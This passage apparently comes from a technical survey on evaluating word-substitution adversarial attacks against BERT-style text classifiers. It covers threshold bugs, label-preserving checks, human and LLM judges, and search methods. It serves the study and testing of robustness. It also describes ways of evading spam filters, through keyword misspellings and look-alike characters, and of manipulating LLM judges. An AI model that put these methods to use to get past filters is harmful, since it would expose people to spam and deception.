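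Morris and colleagues report two success rates for TextFooler on short film reviews, 86.6% in the before-and-after comparison and 91.1% in the search comparison. They don't explain the difference, but the lower figure probably comes from Jin and colleagues, whose accuracy figures before and after the attack give a success rate of 86.6%. The same calculation on Jin and colleagues' results for IMDB and Yelp gives 85.0% and 93.2%, which also match the "before" figures in Morris and colleagues' paper. It doesn't reproduce the figures for SNLI and MultiNLI, so those must have another origin.

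The 91.1% would then come from a new run in TextAttack against a separately trained BERT. The query counts also suggest this, since the average per short review is 166 in the original paper and 77 in the search comparison. If this is right, the before-and-after comparison for short reviews mixes two BERT models, and the like-for-like fall is from 91.1% to 10.6%, or 80.5 points rather than 76.0.

### The same threshold can allow very different edits

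A threshold is hard to interpret without knowing what the code compares. The TextFooler paper gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but TextAttack's developers found 0.5 in TextFooler's released code.

They also found a bug in the sentence check. The code was meant to compute similarity by dividing the angle between two sentence vectors by π and subtracting the result from 1. With the minimum similarity set at 0.5, this would have accepted any angle up to 90 degrees, which is almost no constraint. But the code left out the division, which made the check stricter by reducing the largest acceptable angle to half a radian, or about 29 degrees. The cosine of that angle is 0.878, which is the figure in the table above and TextFooler's best-known threshold.

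The check also has two loopholes. First, it skips texts shorter than its 15-word window, so a 12-word review gets no sentence check. Second, it compares each edit with the previous version of the text rather than with the original. Each edit can shift the text by up to about 29 degrees, so three edits in the same stretch could in principle put it 86 degrees from the original, a cosine of only 0.07, without any edit breaking the rule. Real edits usually shift the text much less, but TextFooler changes around nine words in news stories of about 39 words, so small shifts can still add up.

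In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this loophole. They attacked BERT on 1,000 AG News stories and 1,000 short Yelp reviews, varying only TextFooler's constraints.

| Minimum word similarity | Sentence check | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.878, against the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.878, against the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
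| 0.7 | 0.85, against the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, against the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, against the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The sentence check as released lowers the success rate by less than four points. When similarity is measured against the original text, the same threshold lowers the rate by 64 points on news and 42 on Yelp. "Sentence similarity of at least 0.878" in a paper could refer to either version.

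This probably also explains why removing the sentence check made little difference in the TextFooler paper. When Jin and colleagues removed it, accuracy after the attack on short film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, which raises the success rate only from 87% to 93%. Morris and colleagues' ablation, with a much higher threshold, shows that sentence similarity can matter a great deal.

Applying the same constraint to every attack can still give one of them an advantage. Hauser and colleagues ran PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE first as published and then with TextFooler's minimum word similarity of 0.5. On Yelp, the constraint cut BERT-Attack's success rate from 93.5% to 49.5%, PWWS's from 92.2% to 33.3%, and BAE's from 31.5% to 0.4%. TextFooler already had the constraint and stayed at 90.5%, so it moved from third place to first. It draws its candidate words from the same word vectors that the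 constraint uses, while the other attacks get theirs elsewhere, and few of those pass.

### What the similarity scores miss

Stricter thresholds help only if the scores distinguish good edits from bad ones. Chiang and Lee tested this on attacks against a BERT news classifier, using WordNet to identify true synonyms.

PWWS takes all its replacements from WordNet. Of the 26,600 replacements it made in 4,140 successful attacks, only about 20% were synonyms of the original word in the sense that the sentence used. About 75% were synonyms of some other sense. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", but changing "I highly recommend it" to "I highly urge it" in a film review changes the meaning. In TextFooler's word vectors, the 30 nearest neighbours of each word that the attack changed included, on average, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and about 27 words that were not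 synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word.

They then checked whether word similarity could filter out the bad candidates, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is random guessing. Word similarity separated true synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly (0.98) and from random words quite well (0.90 or more), but did poorly on synonyms of the wrong sense (0.63). It scored 0.43 on other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", because these tend to be closer to the original than true synonyms are. Raising the similarity threshold therefore removes real synonyms and keeps the wrong verb endings.

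The sentence encoder did no better. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with antonyms, the similarity fell about as much as when they used synonyms. Even when they used random common words, the similarity usually stayed above 0.80.

LanguageTool misses most wrong verb endings. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts without detected errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to a wrong form. LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. This weakens the claim that TFAdjusted adds no grammatical errors, since the 0% in Morris and colleagues' results comes from LanguageTool, which also filtered the edits. In one successful TFAdjusted attack, on a news story about Venezuela, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted" and "oil market" became "oil marketed".

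Human ratings support the doubts about sentence similarity. Hauser and colleagues had workers rate individual word replacements from four attacks in context, on a scale of 1 to 7. BAE had the strictest sentence similarity threshold and the lowest average rating, at 1.85. TextFooler had the highest, at 3.47, but only 24% of its replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved). An attack usually replaces several words, and all of them have to be acceptable. If the replacements are independent, the chance of this is about 6% for two words and 1% for three. Averaging over the number of words changed, Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve the meaning. This estimate is rough because replacements in one text are not really independent. It also doesn't measure how many labels became wrong, since a change of meaning need not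 change the correct label.

They also think that 0.9 and 0.98 are too strict. Morris and colleagues chose the points at which the average rating reached "agree", but workers accepted many individual edits with lower scores, and TFAdjusted can't use them. Its success rates of 5% to 15% therefore contain errors in both directions, because the thresholds exclude some acceptable edits and admit some ungrammatical ones. The rates also cover only one kind of edit. Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would perform on full paraphrases that keep the meaning and the grammar.

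### Matching the constraints to an attacker

One reasonable objection to tightening constraints at all is that real attackers don't have to write well. Morris and colleagues accept that some settings call for fewer or looser constraints. For example, when someone shares an illegal PDF, the readers know that the file has been altered and don't mind, so it needn't look untouched. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that security papers should base their rules on a real system and how its attackers behave. It gives the example of email spammers, who deliberately misspell the words that filters look for.

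The 85% to 95% success rates are misleading even for a spammer who can accept bad grammar, because the recipient still has to understand the offer. Many of TextFooler's edits change the meaning, as when "riveting" becomes "baffling" in a film review. In the ablation, dropping only the grammar check raised the success rate by between 0.5 and 1.8 points, which is a rough estimate of what a careless writer gains. LanguageTool is a weak grammar check, so the true gain may be larger, but preserving meaning is still the main limit on synonym attacks. Misspellings suit spammers better, because a reader who can correct a misspelled word still gets its meaning, but a synonym-based test doesn't include them.

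*SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), which tests language models as SMS spam detectors, modified TextAttack so that attacks could change only known spam keywords, by one character each, and had to preserve web addresses and contact details. In a 2026 SMS study, Salman and colleagues used similar rules but included only edits that survived delivery to a real phone, a condition that no similarity score covers.

For other attackers, a sensible set of constraints might look like this:

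| Attacker | What the edit must keep | What the attacker can give up | Suitable constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spammer | A readable offer, working links and numbers | Spelling, grammar | Few characters per keyword, protected links, delivery test |
| Student with a plagiarised essay | Meaning, grammar, a natural style | The original wording | Grammar check, similarity to the original text, no cap on words changed |
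| Distributor of illegal documents | The content | An untouched appearance | Meaning only |
| Author of fake reviews | The opinion, a natural style | The original wording | Meaning and a test of whether readers notice |

A researcher testing whether a classifier copes with ordinary rewording needs the strictest limits on edits, because every bad edit counts as a failure of the model.

Older settings are still in use. TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends thresholds based on human evaluation, but the library's TextFooler recipe keeps the original 0.5 and 0.878 because recipes are meant to reproduce published attacks. Anyone who runs the recipe unchanged in 2026 uses the 2019 constraints, including the comparison with the previous version of the text.

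Robustness to one kind of edit also may not extend to another. Salman and colleagues trained their own spam filters on attacked messages, then tested them against attacks left out of the training. The filters resisted new attacks of the same kind almost as well as the familiar ones, but they remained much more vulnerable to attacks that replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets.

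## Checking that the correct label has not changed

None of the constraints in the previous section checks whether an edit changes the correct label. The attack program compares the prediction on the edited text with the correct label of the original, and counts a mismatch as a successful attack. The mismatch is a model error only if the original label is still correct for the edited text. If an attack turns "an amazing film" into "an awful film" and the prediction changes from positive to negative, the test counts a correct prediction as an error.

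A full definition of success therefore needs one more condition:

success = *G*(*F*, *x*′) and all constraints hold and *y*(*x*′) = *y*(*x*)

Here *y* is the label that a careful reader would give. A program that always computed *y* correctly would be a perfect classifier, so testers have to ask people or use an approximation.

### Similar meaning and an unchanged label

*Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) treats an unchanged label as a separate requirement from similarity to the original. For example, a review with "good" changed to "tolerable" looks much like the original but may no longer be positive.

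An edit can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. *AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that inserts phrases instead of replacing words. One of its tasks is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In one example, both questions are about vehicle accessories that "most people" don't know about, and the attack adds "whom I interviewed" after "most people" in both. A check on meaning would reject this edit because each question has changed, but a check on the label would accept it because the two questions still match.

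The same distinction limits what Chiang and Lee can conclude from their count of synonyms. The PWWS attack had a success rate of 57% on their news classifier, and only about a fifth of its replacements were true synonyms. They write that this makes the high success rate unsurprising, but a badly chosen synonym in a football report rarely turns it into business news. Many of those successes may therefore be real classifier errors on clumsy texts, and only a check of the labels could show how many.

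### How AdvGLUE's makers filtered it

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran the largest label check of this kind to produce AdvGLUE, a published collection of attacked texts for testing other models. They started from five tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language tests. In SST-2, a model classifies the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and in QQP it decides whether two questions from Quora are equivalent. MNLI is the MultiNLI task from the previous section, and RTE is a similar task with only two labels. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

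They used 14 sources of adversarial texts: five word-level attacks, five methods that rewrite sentences or add distracting text, and four sets of human-made examples. The distracting additions (such as "and true is true") and the human-made examples skipped the filtering, because Wang, Xu and colleagues considered them valid already. The other texts had to pass four filters:

1. **Transfer:** The text had to fool all three of the models used to build the collection, which were BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models voting together.
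2. **Size of the edit:** Word-level attacks could change at most 15% of the words. Among sentence-level rewrites, only those with the highest automatic similarity scores stayed in.
3. **Agreement:** Five crowd workers labelled each text, and at least four had to choose the same label. The workers had first labelled 20 ordinary texts as training, with at least 85% correct.
4. **Label:** The majority's label had to match the original one.

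The table shows what share of the successful word-level attacks each filter removed, averaged over the five attacks.

| Task | Transfer | Size of edit | Agreement | Label changed | Total discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 89.6% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 90.5% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 94.4% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 94.6% |
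| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 95.1% |

In their abstract, Wang, Xu and colleagues write that around 90% of the adversarial examples change the original meaning or mislead human annotators. Their table does not support this, because more than three quarters of the texts in every task failed one of the first two filters before any annotator had read them. One of these, the transfer filter, rejects a text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa, even if its label is still correct.

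The texts that annotators did read are better evidence. Across the five tasks, 18% to 31% of these texts had a changed label, and annotators disagreed about another third to a half. Between 29% and 47% passed both checks. These figures don't describe the attacks' whole output. The limit on changed words had already removed the most heavily edited texts, many of which probably had changed labels. The transfer filter probably raised the share of changed labels, because every good model should change its prediction when the correct label changes.

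The pass rate depends heavily on the kind of edit. On SST-2, 37% of the TextFooler texts that annotators read passed both checks, compared with 78% for TextBugger, whose typos readers can usually correct.

Most of the annotators' disagreement also came from the edits. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several people, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for full agreement. The trained workers' kappa was 0.74 on ordinary SST-2 sentences and 0.26 on the attacked sentences. The latter rose to 0.52 after filtering, partly because the filter keeps only texts that people agree on.

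After all four filters, TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 fell from 95.4% to 9.0%. One of the filters is the transfer filter, so the 9.0% does not estimate how often TextFooler causes real errors in one model. If the 37% pass rate held for all of TextFooler's successes, its success rate would be about 35%.

### What labels people give to attacked texts

Jin and colleagues, who introduced TextFooler, had people label a shuffled mix of original and edited texts, and concluded that most edited texts kept their label. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on three attacks against a sentiment classifier for short Yelp reviews. Workers labelled 50 texts for each attack and strength setting as "positive", "negative" or "cannot tell". Xu and colleagues concluded that all the attacks "cheat" to some extent by reversing the sentiment. However, for TextFooler and one other attack, people agreed with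 the original label more often at the stronger setting, which doesn't fit a simple trade-off between strength and validity.

The broadest comparison is in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), which ran nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers and recruited 378 people. Each person labelled five attacked texts and five ordinary ones, one at a time, without seeing two versions of the same text. They labelled 88.8% of the ordinary texts correctly and 71.9% of the attacked ones. In a separate part of the survey, they saw the original and edited texts together and rated how well the edits preserved the meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

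| Attack | People gave the original label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| Faster version of the genetic attack | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |

Guessing between two labels would give 50% accuracy, so people could barely tell the original sentiment of texts from BAE and CLARE. Like BERT-Attack, both attacks take their replacements from a language model, which suggests words that fit the context. Both "good" and "awful" fit in "the film was ___". Chiang and Lee found on average fewer than 0.1 antonyms among BERT's top 30 suggestions for a word, but almost all the other suggestions were unrelated words. The search then picks whichever candidate changes the classifier's prediction, which favours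 words that change the text's actual sentiment.

The table also shows that preserving the meaning is different from preserving the label. PWWS and the Kuleshov attack have the same meaning score, but their label rates differ by 12 points. Hauser and colleagues estimated that nearly all successful attacks like TextFooler fail to preserve the meaning, yet people gave 86% of TextFooler's texts their original sentiment label, almost the same rate as for ordinary texts.

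Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changed words and how often people chose the original label, so limiting that number would not have prevented label changes. They spread their sample evenly over edits of different sizes, up to 40% of the words, so the percentages don't reflect the mix of edit sizes that each attack normally produces. All the texts had at most 50 words, and sentiment was the only task.

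TextFooler's good result does not hold for other tasks. Shao and colleagues compared TextFooler with their own attack on 200 texts per dataset. Three workers labelled each text, and the majority decided the label.

| Texts | Question pairs (QQP) | Long film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| AdvExpander | 80.0% | 84.5% |
| TextFooler | 71.5% | 84.0% |

Each figure is the share of texts for which the majority chose the original label. A film review of over 200 words contains many signs of the writer's opinion, so a few bad synonyms seldom hide it. The correct label for a question pair can depend on one word, such as the "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer", which TextFooler changed to "mechanised".

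People make mistakes even on texts that no attack has changed. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators kept the same sentiment label after a synonym swap for 71% of the texts that the attack had singled out as vulnerable, and for 85% of the original texts. Without the 85% figure, a reader might attribute all of the 29% of changed labels to the attack.

### Correcting a reported success rate

Suppose an attack has a success rate of 60% on correctly labelled inputs, and a human check finds that 30% of the accepted edits changed the true label. Out of 1,000 inputs, the attack reported 600 successes. In 180 of these the new prediction may well be right, which leaves 420 real errors, or 42%. In general, with *s* for the reported rate and *c* for the share of accepted edits that changed the label:

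corrected success rate = *s* × (1 − *c*)

This correction counts the 180 inputs as failed attacks, which may understate the attack's success rate. The search stopped at the first edit that changed the model's prediction. If a label check had rejected that edit, the search could have continued and might have found a valid one. With a perfect label check, the same search would have a success rate between 42% and 60%.

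The human check also adds uncertainty. If annotators checked 100 edits and found that 30 changed the correct label, the 95% Wilson interval for *c* is 22% to 40%, which puts the corrected rate between 36% and 47%.

Shao and colleagues' results on question pairs closely resemble this invented case. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 91.3% to 38.1%, a success rate of 58%. Multiplying that rate by the 71.5% of texts that kept their label gives 42%. AdvExpander cut the accuracy to 44.2%, a success rate of 52%, and multiplying by 80% gives 41%. The adjustment reduces TextFooler's lead from nearly seven points to less than one.

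This calculation overcorrects, because it blames the attack for every wrong human label. With two labels, and if people make mistakes equally often on original and edited texts, the share of changed labels is:

*c* = (*h* − *h*′) / (2*h* − 1)

Here *h* is the share of original texts that people label correctly, and *h*′ is the share of edited texts to which they give the original label. For question pairs, *c* is 19% for TextFooler and 7% for AdvExpander, and the corrected success rates are 47% and 48%. AdvExpander is now slightly ahead, but samples of 200 are too small to establish a one-point difference. For all nine attacks in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study together, the formula lowers the estimated share of changed labels from 28% to 22%. The true share may be lower still, because people rated the edited texts as less clear than ordinary ones (2.60 against 3.44 out of 4) and so probably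 made more mistakes labeling them.

### Similarity scores

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many papers report an automatic similarity score instead. A common one is BERTScore, which represents the words of both texts as BERT vectors, pairs each word with its closest match in the other text, and averages the similarities. The highest possible score is 1.

Sultana and colleagues give an example of two sentences with opposite meanings that get high similarity scores. One calls a project "a complete success, exceeding all expectations", and the other calls it "a complete failure, falling short of all expectations". Their BERTScore is 0.96, and a sentence encoder gives them a cosine similarity of 0.82. But GPT-4o rated their similarity as 1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

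Good rewrites also score too low. In another of their examples, a spam message telling the reader to call a customer service number becomes a polite notice about a billing change, with the same number. It is still spam, but its BERTScore is only 0.83 and its cosine similarity is 0.29. Both are lower than for the two opposite sentences, so no threshold on either score could accept the spam rewrite and reject the reversal.

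### Language models as judges

GPT-4o's correct answer on one easy pair doesn't show how often it is right. Sultana and colleagues used language models to judge similarity throughout their attack, and read some of the results themselves. Llama-3-70B gave high scores to texts that were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. With fake news, the attacking model sometimes invented a new scenario and still received a high score. Sultana and colleagues recommend GPT-4o over Llama-3-70B as a judge.

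The cut-off also affects the result. Raising the required score from 5 to 7 lowered the success rate on SMS spam from 62.9% to 40.6% when Llama was both judge and victim, but hardly changed it when GPT-4o was both (48.5% and 51.5%).

Judging similarity also doesn't establish whether the original label is still correct. In one of Sultana and colleagues' examples, the original text falsely claims that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee to the failed solar company Solyndra. The edited text claims that he supported it. The two claims are similar, but the second could be true even though the first is false, and finding out requires a fact check. Similarly, a rewritten version of hate speech may be too mild to count as hateful. To check the label, the judge needs the classifier's label definitions and should see the edited text on its own, as the human annotators did in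 the studies above.

Recent measurements of how well such judges agree with people are fairly encouraging. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 language models as judges. The scores of 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, and 27 reached the top tier on Cohen's kappa, a version of kappa for two raters. Three papers from 2026 checked their own judges:

- In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 86.7% of 180 yes-or-no labels. Its kappa of 0.71 was within 0.05 of the agreement between people.
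- In *Is it my preference?* (2026), agreement with the final human labels was 88% to 90% across three sets of items, compared with 88.5% to 92% between two people.
- In *CamoDocs* (2026), agreement was 96.4% on whether a model's output conveyed the correct answer.

None of these papers tested whether an attack had changed a text's correct label, and agreement on other tasks may not carry over to this one. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), an early study that used models to rate attacked news titles, pointed out that such abnormal texts may not have appeared in the models' training data. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested models as judges of harmful content and found that they can do well on ordinary data but poorly on the distorted texts that attacks produce. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) shows that judges can also be manipulated,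 with a minimal edit raising one judge's score from 9.3 to 10.0.

The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on when the tester uses the judge. In the earlier example, 420 of the 600 accepted edits were valid. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both valid and invalid edits would pass 378 valid edits and 18 invalid ones if the tester used it once, after the search. The corrected success rate would be 39.6%, close to the true 42%.

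The same judge does much worse inside the search, because the attack can try edits until one passes. If all eight edits that Sultana and colleagues' attack may try on a text are invalid, and the judge independently has a 10% chance of accepting each one, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The attacking model also receives feedback after each round on whether its text was similar enough, so it can adapt to what the judge accepts. A judge inside the search is therefore one more constraint on the attack, and people or a different model must still check the labels of the final texts.

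## Search methods and query budgets on the same model

An attack's success rate on the same classifier depends on its search method and query budget, even when the inputs, constraints and label check are fixed. The query budget limits how many predictions the attack may request for each input, so an attack with a budget of 100 queries fails on any text that it would need more than 100 queries to flip.

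### How large the search space is

Suppose a text has *W* editable words with *T* permitted replacements each. Every word then has *T* + 1 possible forms, counting the original. Leaving out the unedited text, the number of edited texts is:

(*T* + 1)ᵂ − 1

The review "Perfect performance by the actor" has three editable words. With two replacements for each, there are 3³ − 1 = 26 edited texts: 6 with one changed word, 12 with two and 8 with three. An attack could try all 26, but a text with 20 editable words would have 3²⁰ − 1, or about 3.5 billion, edited versions before constraints on the whole sentence remove some.

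### Five search methods

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared five methods that earlier attacks had used. All five try to raise the same score:

score(*x*′) = 1 − *F*(*x*′)

Here *F* is the probability the victim model assigns to the correct label. Each method stops as soon as the model misclassifies a text, and may change each word at most once.

Greedy search tries every permitted replacement for every word, keeps the one change that raises the score most, and starts again from the resulting text. On the five-word review, it scores 6 texts in the first round, 4 in the second and 2 in the third, for a total of at most 12 queries.

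Greedy search with word importance ranking sets the order in which it will try words before it replaces any of them. TextFooler ranks the words by deleting each one in turn. On the same review, this search takes at most 3 queries for the ranking and 6 for the replacements. The order does not change, even if an early replacement makes another word more important.

Beam search is greedy search that keeps the best *b* texts after each round instead of one, where *b* is the beam width. With a width of 2, the search scores 6 texts, keeps the best two, tries 4 further changes to each, and again keeps two for the next round, using up to 18 queries in all. If the best first change does not lead to a successful attack, the search can still build on the second-best.

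The genetic algorithm works on a population of edited texts, 60 in these tests. It creates each one by picking a word at random and swapping in the best replacement for it. In every round it keeps the best text and replaces the other 59 with children. To produce a child, it draws two parents, favouring those with high scores, combines their words, and changes one more word picked at random. It stops after at most 20 rounds.

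Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population of 60 texts for up to 20 rounds. In each round it scores every possible one-word change to each text and samples one. It then mixes the result with the best earlier version of that text and with the best text the population has found so far.

The methods differ greatly in how fast the number of queries they need grows with text length. The last two columns below give the approximate maximum number of queries when every word can be changed and has ten permitted replacements. *g* is the number of rounds and *p* is the population size.

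| Search method | Growth in queries | 20 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with word ranking | *W* × *T* | 220 | 2,200 |
| Greedy | *W*² × *T* | 2,100 | 201,000 |
| Beam search, width 8 | *b* × *W*² × *T* | 15,400 | 1.6 million |
| Genetic algorithm | *g* × *p* × *T* | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Particle swarm | *g* × *p* × *W* × *T* | 240,000 | 2.4 million |

The maximum number of queries for greedy and beam search grows with the square of the text's length, because each round scans all the remaining words and there can be as many rounds as words. The genetic algorithm changes one word per text per round, so its maximum doesn't depend on length. Most searches that succeed use far fewer queries than these limits.

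### Three search spaces and one victim model

When researchers proposed a new search method, they often changed the replacement words or the constraints as well, as in the comparison of TextFooler with the genetic attack. Yoo and colleagues kept the search space fixed while they varied the method, and repeated this in three spaces:

- The first takes replacements from counter-fitted word vectors, with a minimum word similarity of 0.9 and a minimum BERTScore of 0.9.
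- The second takes them from HowNet, a database that describes words by basic units of meaning, with a minimum BERTScore of 0.9.
- The third takes them from WordNet, with a minimum sentence similarity of 0.9.

All three search spaces also require a replacement word to have the same part of speech as the original. The attacks targeted BERT and an older recurrent network, both fine-tuned on Yelp reviews and on short film reviews. BERT was also tested on sentence pairs from SNLI. This gave 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space. The tests used 1,000 texts each from Yelp and SNLI, and 500 film reviews.

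The table below shows the results for BERT on Yelp with no query limit. Each cell gives the success rate as a share of the attacked reviews, followed by the average number of queries.

| Search method | Word vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
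| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Word ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |

The search space affects the success rate more than the search method does. Greedy search succeeds on 39.5% of the reviews in one space and 93.2% in another, a gap of nearly 54 points. Within the first space, the methods that Yoo and colleagues tried range from 29.9% to 47.2%, and the widest spread in any of the three spaces is 24 points. The weakest method in the HowNet space, which takes words in random order and uses 279 queries, succeeds more often than particle swarm does in the word-vector space with over 20,000 queries.

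The higher rates don't necessarily mean more real errors, because Yoo and colleagues assume that an edited text keeps its original label and did not check this with people. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, people gave the original label to only 63.5% of the texts from the published particle swarm attack, which also takes its replacements from HowNet. The benchmark's search space has a BERTScore limit, so its texts may be better, but some of the 93% are probably texts whose sentiment changed.

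The query counts in the table are averages over successful attacks only. In the word-vector space, more than half of the attacks failed with every method, and a failed search usually runs to its end, so the average number of queries per review is higher than the table shows. The averages also cover different reviews for each method. A stronger method succeeds on some harder texts, which raise its average.

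A second comparison supports the conclusion about search spaces. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, ran their own search method in the spaces of four published attacks, each time against the method that came with that space. They attacked the same 1,000 texts per dataset throughout. These are the success rates against BERT on MultiNLI:

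| Search space | Original search method | Maheshwary and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm attack | 58.0% | 56.1% |
| Genetic attack | 83.8% | 81.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 86.2% |
| PWWS | 96.8% | 95.1% |

Replacing the search method changes the rate by less than two points in every row, while the same method's rate ranges from 56% to 95% across the four spaces. HowNet, which supplies the words for the particle swarm attack, gives the lowest rates here, although it gave the highest on Yelp in the 2020 benchmark. How permissive a space is therefore depends on the other constraints and the task as well as the source of the words.

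### What the order of the words contributes

The random-order rows are an ablation, a test that removes one component of a method to measure what it contributes. The attack still uses the victim model's scores to choose the best replacement for each word, but it goes through the words in random order. On Yelp in the word-vector space, it succeeds on 29.9% of the reviews, compared with 33.7% when it ranks the words by deletion. Ranking therefore raises the success rate by 3.8 percentage points and triples the number of queries.

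Ranking adds almost 20 points in the HowNet space but less than half a point in the WordNet space. On the short film reviews with word vectors, random order does slightly better than ranking, at 17.6% against 17.0%, a difference of three texts out of 500.

Yoo and colleagues don't explain why the gap varies so much. With unlimited queries, both versions can go through every word, so a bad order should make little difference unless something stops the attack early, as a limit on similarity to the original text can. Each replacement uses up some of the permitted difference, and an attack that changes unimportant words first may have none left for the important ones. This would explain the large gap in the HowNet space if replacements there reach the BERTScore limit quickly.

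The numbers of changed words are consistent with this explanation. In the HowNet space, on Yelp reviews that every method had flipped, the random-order attack changed 7.5% of the words, compared with 5.1% for ranking by deletion.

Maheshwary and colleagues ran a similar ablation on BERT in the PWWS space, which has no limit on sentence similarity. Attacking words in random order succeeded on 90.5% of long film reviews and 87.3% of Yelp reviews, compared with 96.4% and 92.6% for their full ranking method. The two attacks differed more in how much text they changed. On Yelp, the random-order attack changed 15.0% of the words and the full method changed 9.8%. A 90% success rate in a loose search space is therefore weak evidence of an effective search method, because an attack with no ranking can come close to it. Ranking mostly reduces the number of words changed, which makes the edited text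 more likely to keep its meaning.

Ranking words by the model's gradients did not help much either, although it requires white-box access. Yoo and colleagues found that the two simplest black-box rankings, which delete each word or replace it with a placeholder, did as well or better in 12 of the 15 combinations. On Yelp in the HowNet space, attacks succeeded on 77.6% of reviews when they ranked words by gradients and 91.9% when they ranked them by deletion.

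### What a more expensive search buys

Particle swarm has the highest success rate in every column of the Yelp table. Across the whole benchmark, its success rate was 1.2 points higher than that of beam search with a width of 8, but it averaged 6.3 times as many queries, or 10.8 times as many if one extreme case is included. In that case, BERT on SNLI with word vectors, both methods succeeded on 20.1% of the pairs, while beam search averaged 18 queries and particle swarm 1,248.

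Almost all of the gain comes from long texts. The published differences average 2.8 points in particle swarm's favor on Yelp and 0.1 points on the two collections of short texts. A short text with strict constraints has a small search space, and beam search probably finds most of the successful edits in it, so spending more queries adds little.

The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations and had a higher success rate in only one. It had beaten TextFooler's search under equal constraints in Morris and colleagues' test, and it did so again here on Yelp with word vectors, by 37.6% to 33.7%. But plain greedy search beat both, with less than a sixth of the genetic algorithm's queries. The genetic algorithm can therefore look strong or weak depending on which simpler method a paper compares it with.

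PWWS, which several later papers use for comparison, ranks words by combining the effect of masking each word with the effect of its best replacement, so it has to try all the replacements before making its first change. It used more queries than greedy search in 8 of the 15 combinations, while greedy search had a success rate 2.5 points higher on average.

The success rate also doesn't measure how many words each method changes. On Yelp reviews that every method flipped in the word-vector space, beam search changed 3.2% of the words, compared with 6.6% for particle swarm and 6.9% for ranking by deletion. Particle swarm's small lead in success rate might therefore shrink or disappear if people checked the labels.

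### How the ranking changes with the query budget

All of these rates assume unlimited queries. With a budget of *q* queries per input, the success rate is:

*S*(*q*) = inputs flipped within *q* queries / all attacked inputs

The success rate *S*(*q*) cannot fall as the query budget *q* grows. If the tester records how many queries each success took, one long run gives the rate for every smaller budget, provided the search doesn't change its behaviour to suit the budget. When a success rate is reported without its budget, readers can't tell where it lies on the curve of *S*(*q*) against *q*.

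Yoo and colleagues plotted success rates for budgets of up to 20,000 queries on Yelp and up to 3,000 on the shorter texts. On both review datasets, word-ranking methods reach fairly high success rates within a few queries. Greedy and beam search overtake them later, while the genetic algorithm and particle swarm lag behind. At the smallest budgets, trying words in random order works better than ranking them by deletion, which uses its first queries to produce the ranking.

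On SNLI, ranking the words first never saves as many queries as it uses. With replacements drawn from word vectors, greedy search succeeds on 19.8% of the pairs with an average of 7 queries, while ranking by deletion succeeds on 18.5% with 22. Few words have a permitted replacement in that space, so trying every replacement takes fewer queries than ranking the words.

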